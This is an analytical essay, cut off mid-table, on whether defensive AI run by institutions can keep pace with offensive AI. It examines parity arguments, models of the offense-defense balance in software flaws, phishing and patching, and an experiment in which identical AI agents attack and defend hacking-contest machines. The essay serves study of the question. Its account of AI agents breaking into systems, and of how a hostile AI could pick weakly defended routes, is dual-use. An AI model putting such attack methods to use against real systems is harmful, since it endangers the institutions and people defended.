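# Can defensive AI run by institutions keep pace with offensive AI?

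## The argument that defenders with comparable AI neutralize attackers

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence that people use to prevent, detect, repair or recover from attacks. Offensive AI plans or carries out attacks, whether people direct it or it acts on its own. Institutions here are organizations that defend themselves or others, such as banks, mail providers, software makers, hospitals and government agencies. Banks use AI to spot stolen cards, mail providers use it to sort messages, and software makers use it to search their code for flaws. Criminals can use similar models to write fraudulent messages and search for the same flaws. It is an open question whether institutions can hold harm steady or reduce it as AI improves for everyone. One common answer, the parity argument, is that they can, because their models will be about as good as the attackers' and they have more money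 and computers to run them on.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument in a July 2024 letter that accompanied a new generation of Meta's Llama models. The models are open-weight, which means that Meta publishes their parameters (the numbers that training produces) and anyone, including criminals, can download, run and modify them. Zuckerberg wrote, in a passage that TIME quoted, that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors" who have less compute, or processing power. He was addressing deliberate misuse. For accidental harm, he argued that outsiders can inspect open systems and improve them.

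He returned to the subject in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that people in a free society have tools they can use for good or harm, but the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He expects AI to preserve that pattern because defenders can afford more compute, so they will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes their models will be better too. His reasoning is that a model does more when its owner runs it for longer or runs many copies of it, so a party that can afford a thousand times as many runs has a large advantage over another with the same model.

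His security examples come mostly from software, where a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, such as a login page that lets in anyone who types a certain malformed password. An exploit is a working method or program for using the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects a system only once somebody has installed it there. Each disclosed vulnerability gets an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalog that attackers can read as easily as defenders can.

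Zuckerberg claims that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people find the vulnerabilities and users can easily move to the newest version. He expects the same of widely available AI. As an example, he says Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He extends the reasoning to a future in which everyone has superintelligent help with security.

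His near-term proposals are more cautious than his thesis. He wants AI developers to commit engineers to hardening critical infrastructure and to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. He also wants them to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so that officials can find and patch weaknesses before the public gets the finished model. The government would hardly need this head start if similar models and bigger budgets were enough. He relies on parity even less for biological and chemical weapons, where he asks for humility because history offers few precedents. His policy proposals there are controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments.

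### Other versions of the argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in January 2024. If somebody builds a badly behaved AI, he told TIME, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. LeCun wants open research to move so fast that the bad side always trails. That requires a lasting lead, so he assumes more than Zuckerberg does. Open release is an odd way to get a lead, since it gives each advance to both sides at once, though LeCun would presumably reply that far more people will use the advance well than badly. His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would remove. LeCun answered that Americans can buy extremely powerful guns while the police keep their legal monopoly. His example shows that a legal monopoly can coexist with widely available weapons, but not that the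 result is safe, and he went on to call guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

An earlier version of LeCun's argument, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes on his website, relies instead on specialization. LeCun imagined that someone had built a malevolent general AI, and proposed building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He reasoned that with the same computing resources, the narrow AI should win because it would devote all of them to that goal, while the general AI would have to use some to take over the world. In everyday security, however, specialization often helps the attacker. A thief needs only one way into a bank, while the bank has to guard every way in and also serve its customers.

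Marc Andreessen discusses five AI risks in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay published by a16z, the venture capital firm he cofounded. He accepts only one of them, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He would enforce the laws that already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and he calls for "major efforts" to use AI in cyberdefense, biological defense and the hunt for terrorists. He argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it powerful in the hands of people whose job is to prevent harm. His prediction of a safer world is conditional on society shifting to defense the effort he thinks it now wastes on trying to ban AI. His one worked example is countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures, which let people show that a recording is genuine. A sound signature scheme doesn't require a better AI than the forger's,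 so the example isn't really a contest between models.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, supports this argument at most in part. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses the abbreviation for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense, such as air filtering, wastewater monitoring for new diseases and open-source vaccines, without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He doesn't think spreading AI widely is enough, because where attack is easier than defense, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. Buterin thinks people have to build the protection that Zuckerberg mostly expects to follow from wide distribution.

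Much of the dispute over open-weight models depends on whether the parity argument holds. If it does, governments lose one of their better reasons to restrict such models. Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others raise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, responded to the 2026 essay in Fortune (2026) by calling on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. Both sides have commercial interests, though these don't determine whether the argument is sound. Zuckerberg has suggested that companies selling closed models have a business reason to warn against open ones, while Meta's own business, by his account in Fortune (2025), doesn't rely on selling access to models.

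### The four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it seems to need four premises:

1. Access: defenders have models at least as good as the attackers'.
2. Resources: defenders have more compute and money.
3. Adoption: defenders put the models to work in time, and in the places where attacks land.
4. Conversion: equal capability, once both sides apply it, limits harm at least as well as it causes harm.

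The conclusion doesn't follow if any one of these assumptions is false. If attackers have models a generation ahead, a bank's larger budget may only buy more copies of a tool that misses the attack. If the models are equal but the attacker is a state with more compute than its target, the defender no longer has the advantage in resources. A hospital may license the best model on the market and still lose its records a month later because nobody has connected the model to the old patient database. Even a defender that meets all these conditions can lose to a kind of attack that is far more expensive to stop than to launch.

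A rough inequality shows how the premises interact. Let *A* be what attackers spend and *D* what defenders have available. Let *m* be the quality of the defenders' models relative to the attackers', so that *m* = 1 means equal models, and let *p* be the share of the defenders' resources that is at work in time and in the right places. Finally, let *k* be the offense-defense balance, the amount a defender must spend to offset one unit of spending by the attacker. Defenders hold the line when

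*m* × *p* × *D* ≥ *k* × *A*

Suppose that defenders have the same models as attackers and a hundred times the resources, and that offsetting each dollar spent on attack takes ten dollars of defense. Defenders then need 10 percent of their resources in place to offset everything the attackers have. They succeed if they have 20 percent in place, but fail if they have only 5 percent.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another, since a rich enough defender can tolerate an unfavorable *k*. But no fixed advantage in money or models will protect a defender whose *p* is close to zero or who faces an attack that no budget can offset. The inequality is simplified, because it treats all defenders as one pool, when in practice an attacker can look for the least protected one. It still shows that Zuckerberg's 2024 sentence covers *m* and *D* but leaves out *p* and *k*.

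### Objections to each premise

Access to the same model may help attackers more than defenders. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it and bar those who abuse it. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that attacks on open systems are much easier to find, and that nobody can fix weaknesses discovered in an open model after its release. But closed models may not keep attackers out for long. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that China could steal them from most technology companies. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the AI safety group Control AI, replied in TIME that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". And if rivals absorb AI innovations within months, as Zuckerberg wrote in 2026, any lead that defenders get from early access will probably be short.

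The most direct reply to Zuckerberg's argument about resources came from Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," he told TIME, adding that the most authoritarian states would likely use models like Llama to keep their power and commit injustices. For a dissident in such a state, the institution with more compute is the attacker. Buterin has a related worry about militaries. He considers them the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and safety rules usually exempt them. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered attacks threaten countries with young institutions and little money far more than they threaten Silicon Valley. The world's defenders may outspend its attackers many times over in total while a provincial hospital has less to spend than the gang that targets it.

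Defenses take time to adopt, and attackers don't have to wait. A software maker may write a patch in a day, but a hospital may then spend weeks testing it on equipment that it can't switch off. The delay is likely to be worst at trailing-edge organizations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. Miotti similarly argues that a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years. Buterin's critics told him that half a century would be enough to build good defenses, but that human-level AI looks more like three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. He found this the most compelling criticism of his program. He answers partly by proposing incentives, such as making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over in the course of doing catastrophic harm. Liability would give them a strong reason to secure the equipment beforehand.

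The two sides disagree most about the premise of conversion. Bengio considers the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He doubts that an owner's goodwill guarantees that their AI will behave well, and he adds that even a majority of good AIs might lose, depending on the offense-defense balance. A hostile AI could choose the route of attack where defense is weakest. In his example, an attacker develops a pathogen in secret and releases it at once, while the defender still has to look for a cure.

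Miotti says that attackers need to be lucky only once, while defenders need to be lucky every time. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a defender has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeds is about 63 percent. If the defender becomes a tenth as likely to miss an attack, stopping each with 99.9 percent probability, but AI multiplies the number of attacks by ten, that chance is still about 63 percent.

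How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack does. A bank can lose money to fraudsters every day and remain profitable, but no society can accept an engineered pandemic as a routine loss. One success also doesn't always complete an attack. An intruder in a computer network usually has to take several more steps after getting in, and defenders can detect him at any of them.

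Software also helps the proponents' case because its makers can search the code before they release it, and a patch removes a vulnerability for everyone who installs it. Zuckerberg's long-run optimism rests on this, since he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. The nearest thing to a patch in biology is a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute. So conversion may hold for software but fail for pathogens.

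### Measuring whether defenders keep pace

Institutions keep pace if harm holds steady or falls as attackers improve. The measure has to be an outcome, such as money stolen or days of hospital care lost. Tool quality is a poor substitute, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a mail provider receives a million fraudulent messages a day and blocks 99 percent of them, so 10,000 reach their targets. It then installs a better AI filter that blocks 99.5 percent, but the fraudsters also have AI and now send three million messages a day, so 15,000 get through. If the new messages are also better written and fool 2 percent of readers instead of 1 percent, the number of victims triples from 100 a day to 300, even though the filter's error rate has halved.

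The provider can't simply make the filter stricter, because that would produce more false positives, which are harmless messages, payments or pieces of code that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose the provider also carries 100 million honest messages a day. A stricter setting that blocks one in a thousand of them would block 100,000 honest messages to catch at most 15,000 more fraudulent ones.

Real figures raise the same difficulty. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that Facebook's automatic systems had caught about 25 percent of hate speech five years earlier and that the share taken down automatically had since reached 95 percent, with some false positives and some misses. If those are shares of all hate speech on the site, the share the systems missed fell from 75 percent to 5, and users would have seen much less hate speech unless its volume had grown close to fifteenfold.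 But if 95 percent is the systems' share of the posts that Facebook removed, the figure leaves out posts that nobody caught, and it can rise while users see more hate speech than before. A count of how often users saw such posts would show whether they were seeing less hate speech.

A bank may halve its yearly fraud losses and still be exposed to a single attack that shuts down its payment system for a month, so smaller losses don't establish safety from the worst case. People often infer from better defensive AI tools that losses will fall, and from smaller losses that institutions are safe from catastrophe, but each inference needs its own evidence.

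The argument's premises about access, resources and adoption each need different evidence. Comparisons of open and closed models are evidence about access, as are records of who gets new models early. For resources, budgets are more useful when broken down by institution, because totals hide the differences between institutions. Evidence about adoption includes surveys of banks, hospitals and agencies, and the time between a patch's release and its installation.

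Conversion is harder to observe. Mathematical models can show how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides gain capability together, but the answer depends on the modeler's assumptions. Experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders test it more directly. But the experimenters choose each side's models and make sure the defender is switched on, so a win for defense in the laboratory doesn't show whether a real hospital would have had the defender running.

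The long records of spam filtering and payment fraud come closest to testing all four premises together, because losses depend on all four. For the same reason, it is hard to tell which premise explains a falling loss rate. Records of automated patching can distinguish between finding a flaw, fixing it, and getting the fix installed. A single well-documented incident often reveals exactly what failed, but the incidents that reach the news are not a representative sample of attacks. Most of this evidence concerns adversaries who want money or information and will try again if they fail. Nobody has a comparable series of losses for adversaries who want to cause a catastrophe and need to succeed only once.

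## Mathematical models of both sides gaining capability

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance often changes as both sides invest more. Stating it as a single ratio, such as ten dollars of defense for every dollar of attack, assumes that it stays the same at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws. In both models, rising investment on both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

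The pattern matters to the parity argument because AI that improves for everyone acts much like a rise in everyone's investment. If both sides are still at the low end, equal progress makes defenders worse off at first and helps them only later. Whether attackers have the advantage today is a separate question, which scholars have debated for decades. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), they have not reached a consensus but appear to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage.

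### How Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance

They start from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to relate what each side invests in a conflict to the result. In their version,

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

where *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and E[*S*] is the degree of success the attacker can expect. Investment can mean dollars, but it can also mean capability, such as the number of flaws a team is able to find in a month. A better tool then counts as a larger investment even if nobody spends more.

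They derive two measures from this function. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacker's investment that achieves a chosen level of success, so a high value means that the attacker can invest much less than the defender and still succeed. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does as both investments grow at a constant ratio, for instance one to one. The parity argument is mostly about success-from-a-ratio, since its premise is that the two sides' models stay level and its conclusion is that attacks will fail.

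In an example of the invasion model, an army must defend ten points along a border without knowing where the attacker will strike. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there, and neither side can usefully place more than one unit of force at one point. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads it evenly across the ten points, the attacker sends its whole unit to one of them, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker still can't usefully bring more than one to any point, and nothing gets through.

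Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in the Second World War. France hadn't extended them along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason. If both sides had had twice the resources, the war might well have gone better for the defender.

### The search for software flaws

A zero day is a vulnerability that the software's developers and users don't know about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, where "the defender" means everybody with an interest in patching the software, taken together. Let *N* be the number of flaws, and measure effort so that one unit yields one expected discovery. Then

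E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The minimums only stop either side from finding more flaws than exist.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. Ratio-for-success also rises and falls. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units against a defender who puts in one unit, and two units against a defender who puts in five, so five times the defensive effort less than doubles the effort the attacker needs. Against a defender who puts in nine, the attacker has to find all ten flaws, and if the defender puts in more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

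If an attacker and a defender each find a few flaws at random, they will rarely find the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds early on is a zero day. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few new zero days.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders' searches for flaws barely reduce the stock of flaws attackers hold, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort, and the most sophisticated study of rediscovery they knew of supported his view, though it was inconclusive. They disagree with him about what happens when defenders search far more.

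Their formula uses three simplifications: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until the flaws run out. They report that reasonable adjustments, such as correlated discoveries or diminishing returns, don't change the basic mechanism. The model also has only one round. They suspect more rounds wouldn't change the pattern, but did not explore this in depth.

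### A worked illustration

Dividing each side's effort by the number of flaws gives a simpler form. Let *a* be the chance that the attacker finds any given flaw and *d* the chance that the defender finds it. The attacker alone then holds, on average,

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

flaws. The numbers below are an illustration and describe no real product. They assume 100 flaws and equally capable sides.

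| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 1 |

The share of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks when each side finds half of all flaws. If each finds 10 percent today, better tools for both will raise that share from 9 percent to 25 percent. It will not fall back to 9 percent until both sides find 90 percent.

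A richer defender does better at every level. If the attacker always finds flaws at a tenth of the defender's rate, every number in the last column falls to a tenth of its value, so the peak is 2.5 instead of 25. Zuckerberg's point about compute holds here, though the peak still comes when the defender finds half the flaws.

If an average of one flaw remains, there is still about a 63 percent chance that the attacker has at least one to use. This is the same as the chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds when each has a 1 percent chance of success. To reduce that chance to 1 percent against an attacker this capable, the defender would have to find about 99.99 percent of the flaws.

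**Many attackers.** Suppose *n* attackers search independently and each finds a given flaw with probability *a*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*, which replaces *a* in the model. If there are 100 flaws, *a* = 0.1, and the defender finds each flaw with probability *d* = 0.9, a single attacker finds on average one flaw that the defender missed. Ten attackers together find 6.5, and as their number grows the total approaches all 10 that the defender missed. To get back to one flaw against ten attackers, the defender would have to find about 98.5 percent of flaws instead of 90. Defenders can also pool their work, and more easily than attackers can, because friendly finders report flaws while rival criminals have reasons to keep theirs secret.

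**Late fixes.** If defenders find flaws but fix only a fraction *f* of them before attackers can use them, *d* becomes *d* × *f*. In the last row of the table, where each side finds 99 percent, the attacker has about 11 usable flaws instead of one if defenders fix nine-tenths of their finds in time, and 50 if they fix half.

When *f* is 0.5 or less, the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern disappears. The attacker's total keeps rising until both sides find everything, so shared progress in searching never starts to favor defense. This seems to me the most damaging result of this exercise for a parity argument that rests on models and compute alone.

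Suppose attackers and defenders each search once a year, each side independently finds 90 percent of the flaws present, and defenders patch all the flaws they find. If the code starts with 100 flaws and no new code is added, attackers know of 9 unpatched flaws after the first year, about one after the second and 0.1 after the third. If developers add 20 flaws a year, that number settles at about 2, and if they add 100, at about 10. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find large majorities of their flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

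**Similar models.** Suppose instead that the two sides' discoveries overlap more than they would by chance. Let *c* be the share of the attacker's discoveries that the defender also makes. The attacker alone then holds *N* × *a* × (1 − *c*) flaws. If each side independently finds half of 100 flaws, *c* is 0.5 and the attacker alone holds 25. If *c* is 0.8, that number falls to 10, and if both sides run the same model and find exactly the same flaws, it falls to zero.

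Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimized tools may well overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do, which would favor defenders. Overlap among attackers also helps defenders, since in this model ten criminals who find the same flaws are no more dangerous than one. Widely shared AI models may therefore help defenders by making everyone's discoveries alike.

But an attacker can try to undo this. He can run the public model, ignore the vulnerabilities it finds quickly, assuming defenders have patched them, and focus on the rest. Or he can modify an open-weight model so that it searches differently. The two effects work in opposite directions, and Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term impact of automation ambiguous.

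### Early estimates of overlap

In 2015, well before language models could search code, Katie Moussouris worked with researchers at MIT, Harvard and Facebook on a model of the zero-day market. She was then chief policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to report flaws). Facebook funded the work. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the model estimated a 9 percent overlap between the flaws that offense and defense find in young software, and a 0.8 percent overlap in mature products. These figures are model estimates, not counts of the flaws attackers actually held.

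Moussouris and her colleagues wanted defenders to aim for "bug collisions", which happen when a defender finds a flaw that is already in someone's offensive stockpile. In HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, she writes that better tools shrink these stockpiles more efficiently than extra people do, especially for mature software. She also argues against trying to outbid the black market, because she expects that if defenders paid six-figure sums for individual flaws, developers would quit their jobs to hunt for bounties and nobody would be left to fix the flaws.

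Estimates from records of real flaws were higher. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock* that 12.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in their dataset had been independently rediscovered, compared with 1 to 9 percent in earlier work. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the original disclosure. Before revision, the study had put the overall rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year.

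The duplicate rate differs a good deal between products. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, includes an earlier dataset with a rate of 17.1 percent for the Firefox browser and 2.4 percent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The OpenSSL rate is based on two duplicates among 85 flaws, so one more duplicate would have raised it by more than a percentage point.

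If the 12.7 percent figure also applied to attackers and defenders, an attacker with 50 flaws would lose about six to defensive discovery. At 0.8 percent, he would lose less than one on average. Either way, human-era searching looks like the low end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where Rescorla was right. But the figures measure how often two researchers report the same flaw, not how often a criminal and a researcher both find it, and criminals may look in different places. The figures also describe people using the tools of that time, so counts of duplicate finds from 2026 are a better guide to what AI searchers do.

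### Attacks with no finite list of gaps

Garfinkel and Dafoe also ask what would make their pattern appear in other kinds of conflict. They give four conditions that are jointly sufficient:

- Full defensive coverage of any one route of attack stops attacks by that route.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a route where his coverage well exceeds the defender's.
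- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and has some success if it succeeds on at least one.

Missile defense probably does not meet the condition of full coverage. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a hundred missiles against a hundred interceptors produce ten. In general, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor works, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. Under this formula, the attacker always gains when both sides grow in proportion. To reverse this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way before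 they were that dense.

Fraudulent email resembles missiles more than software flaws. The model assumes that a program has a limited number of flaws at any moment, and a patched flaw stays patched. Blocking one fraudulent email doesn't make the next any less dangerous, and the sender can always write more. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism for future work, so their result is not evidence that defense eventually wins in those fields.

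They also distinguish growth in the amount of capability from technology that changes the contest itself. If AI finds twice as many flaws of a familiar kind, both sides move along the existing curve, but if it invents a new form of attack, they move to a different curve that is hard to predict from the old one.

### A model of phishing

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used simple models of cybersecurity to study phishing, the search for software flaws, and the race to patch them. They set the models' inputs from existing studies where they could, then changed them to represent advances in AI.

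In their phishing model, an attacker sends *M* emails to one organization and wants somebody to click before any person or filter reports a message. If *q* is the chance that a recipient clicks, *h* the chance that a person reports a given email and *s* the chance that software flags it, the chance of an undetected intrusion is

[1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*] × [(1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)]^*M*

Each additional email makes a click more likely but also makes a report more likely, so there is a best number to send.

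| Scenario | Click | Human report | Software flag | Best number of emails | Undetected intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a person who tailors each email | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| The same, with a better filter | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

The filter becomes 25 times as likely to catch an email, but the organization ends up as exposed as before. By the same formula, the improved filter would have cut the chance of an undetected intrusion from 28 percent to about 3.5 percent against the old, generic emails.

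Lohn and Jackson conclude that AI changes fairly little for organizations that attackers already target. A campaign of nine emails, or two, is small enough to write by hand, so a determined attacker didn't need AI. They expect more change at obscure organizations, which attackers may now give individual attention. I find their conclusion about existing targets persuasive only for organizations that already receive carefully tailored emails. An organization that has so far received generic emails would move from the first row of the table to the second.

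The results also depend on generous assumptions about defense. Lohn and Jackson assume that a single report lets the defenders find every other email in the campaign, and they say that a 25 percent detection rate may be too optimistic. They also treat each email as independent, which may not hold if one AI system writes all of them in a similar style.

### Whether the flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's good news for defenders depends on somebody finding nearly all the flaws. Lohn and Jackson's second model gives a reason to doubt that this happens soon. They describe the rate of discovery as

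*R* = *C* × *t*^(−*α*)

where *t* is time spent searching, *C* sets the initial rate, and *α* measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. If *α* is above one, the total number of discoveries levels off. Below one, it keeps growing.

One study that Lohn and Jackson draw on tested fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Fuzzing had an *α* between 2 and 4, while people in bug bounty programs, taken as a group, had an *α* of about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson estimate *C* at 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the people, with time in weeks. With those values and an *α* of 3 for the fuzzer, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within ten weeks. The people find about 97 in the first year and are still finding one every two weeks after ten years.

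Lohn and Jackson conclude that a faster searcher helps defenders, because the developer can run it before release and fix what it finds. A more creative searcher, with a lower *α*, might do harm by finding new flaws long after millions of people have installed the software. They advise funders to favor speed over creativity.

The warning is sound if patches are slow, but I doubt the advice would work. Attackers won't give up creative tools just because defenders do, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model a defender who holds back alone only leaves more zero days for the other side. The two papers also differ about the supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a fixed number that both sides can exhaust, while Lohn and Jackson's power law implies an endless supply when *α* is below one. Lohn and Jackson accept that the real number must be finite, but they saw no sign that human searchers were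 near the limit.

### The race between patching and exploitation

Lohn and Jackson's third model starts when a vulnerability becomes public. Defenders have to write a patch and get it installed, while attackers have to write an exploit. The model omits the time it takes to spread an exploit, because attackers can already do that very quickly.

Developers have a patch ready before disclosure for 78 percent of vulnerabilities. The model covers the other 22 percent, most of which get a patch within about two months. Installation is slower. Lohn and Jackson assume that the share of systems that have installed an available patch after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/144), which reaches half after about 100 days. For exploits, they fitted a curve to a public database. On that curve, about half of vulnerabilities have a working exploit within 50 days.

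The share of systems that an attacker could break into using a given flaw is the share still unpatched multiplied by the chance that an exploit exists. This share peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and is still 8.5 percent after a year. Lohn and Jackson compare how different advances would change it by day 100 in a companion report for policymakers.

| Advance | Exposed systems on day 100, compared with no advance |
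|---|---|
| Instant patch writing | about 20% fewer |
| Patch installation five times as fast | about 75% fewer |
| Instant exploit writing | 60% more |
| Instant patch writing and instant exploit writing | 30% more |

Lohn and Jackson describe the effect of faster installation as a 400 percent decrease, which is impossible. Their equations give roughly a fourfold decrease.

The last row is close to a direct test of the parity argument. Both sides get perfect automation of the task they care about, and defenders end up worse off because they still have to install the patch on their machines. Administrators test patches first because a faulty one can do as much damage as an attack, while an attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again.

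Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, shows that an early patch doesn't guarantee that systems will be protected. A researcher told the Apache Software Foundation about the flaw on November 24, 2021, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on December 9. Four months later, systems all over the internet were still vulnerable.

Installing patches faster would help even if attackers could write exploits instantly. Under the same equations, installing them five times as fast would leave about 15 percent of systems exposed on day 100, compared with about 37 percent in the original case. Defenders would still be badly exposed in the first days, when exploits exist and hardly anybody has installed the patch.

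The installation curve also gives a rough idea of *f*, the fraction of found flaws that defenders fix in time. For a typical machine on that curve, *f* stays below one-half for the first 100 days after a patch comes out. If an attacker can write an exploit in less time than that, better searching on both sides never comes to favor the defender. The curve comes from a 2015 study, and Lohn and Jackson say that installation has been getting faster. Machines that update automatically may get patches much sooner than the curve shows, and machines at organizations that are slow to patch may get them much later.

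### What would have to be measured

In these models, attackers' success can rise, fall or stay the same when both sides are equally capable, so equal capability alone doesn't establish that defenders will win. Progress doesn't necessarily favor attackers either, even though they need only one way in, because a defender who finds and fixes nearly every vulnerability can leave them nothing to use. Which of these outcomes occurs is an empirical question, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the potential changes in the balance as significant and difficult to measure.

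The most important unknown is the share of flaws that defenders find. It can't be measured directly, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but two teams can estimate it by searching separately. If one team finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 of these were found by both, then the first team has found half of the second team's flaws. That suggests the first team has found half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 100.

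The estimate fails if both teams use similar AI models. They will find the same flaws regardless of how many are left, and the defender will think he is closer to finishing than he is. If the overlap in the example were 36 instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 56 flaws, and the first team would believe it had found 90 percent of them. The estimate is safer if the second team searches by a quite different method.

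The overlap between the flaws defenders find and those attackers find is harder to observe, since criminals don't publish their stockpiles. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studies the Chromium and Firefox browsers, ties the value of reporting a flaw partly to a related quantity, the chance that an attacker would exploit the flaw before another friendly finder reported it. Investigators can learn something about this chance by checking whether defenders had already found the flaws used in real attacks.

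Patching is the easiest part to measure. Vendors and security companies can record when a patch comes out, when an exploit first appears, and how many machines are still unpatched on each day in between. The records need to separate hospitals from cloud providers and old equipment from new, and they need to be recent, because an exploit that took 50 days to write when Lohn and Jackson fitted their curve may take an AI system a few hours.

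## Experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders

Researchers running a laboratory contest can set access, resources and adoption in advance, leaving only the parity argument's premise of conversion to test. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested that premise directly by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results.

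### The same model on both sides

The agents competed on Hack The Box, an online hacking platform, in a contest where two teams receive identical Linux machines with security flaws. During a 15-minute match, each team tries to break into the other's machine while protecting its own. A team earns 100 points for reading a secret file that belongs to an ordinary user of the opponent's machine, and 200 for reading one that belongs to its administrator. It can also earn up to 200 points for keeping its own services running.

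Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender started with the administrator's password to its own machine, while the attacker started with only its target's network address.

The 23 matches produced 46 attack attempts and 46 defense attempts. Attackers got into the opposing machine 13 times, while defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

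But a defender that patches one flaw may leave others open or break the service it is protecting, so Balassone and colleagues applied two stricter standards. The first required the defender to patch a flaw and keep the service fully available. The second also required that the attacker never got in.

| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
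| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Defender patches and keeps the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
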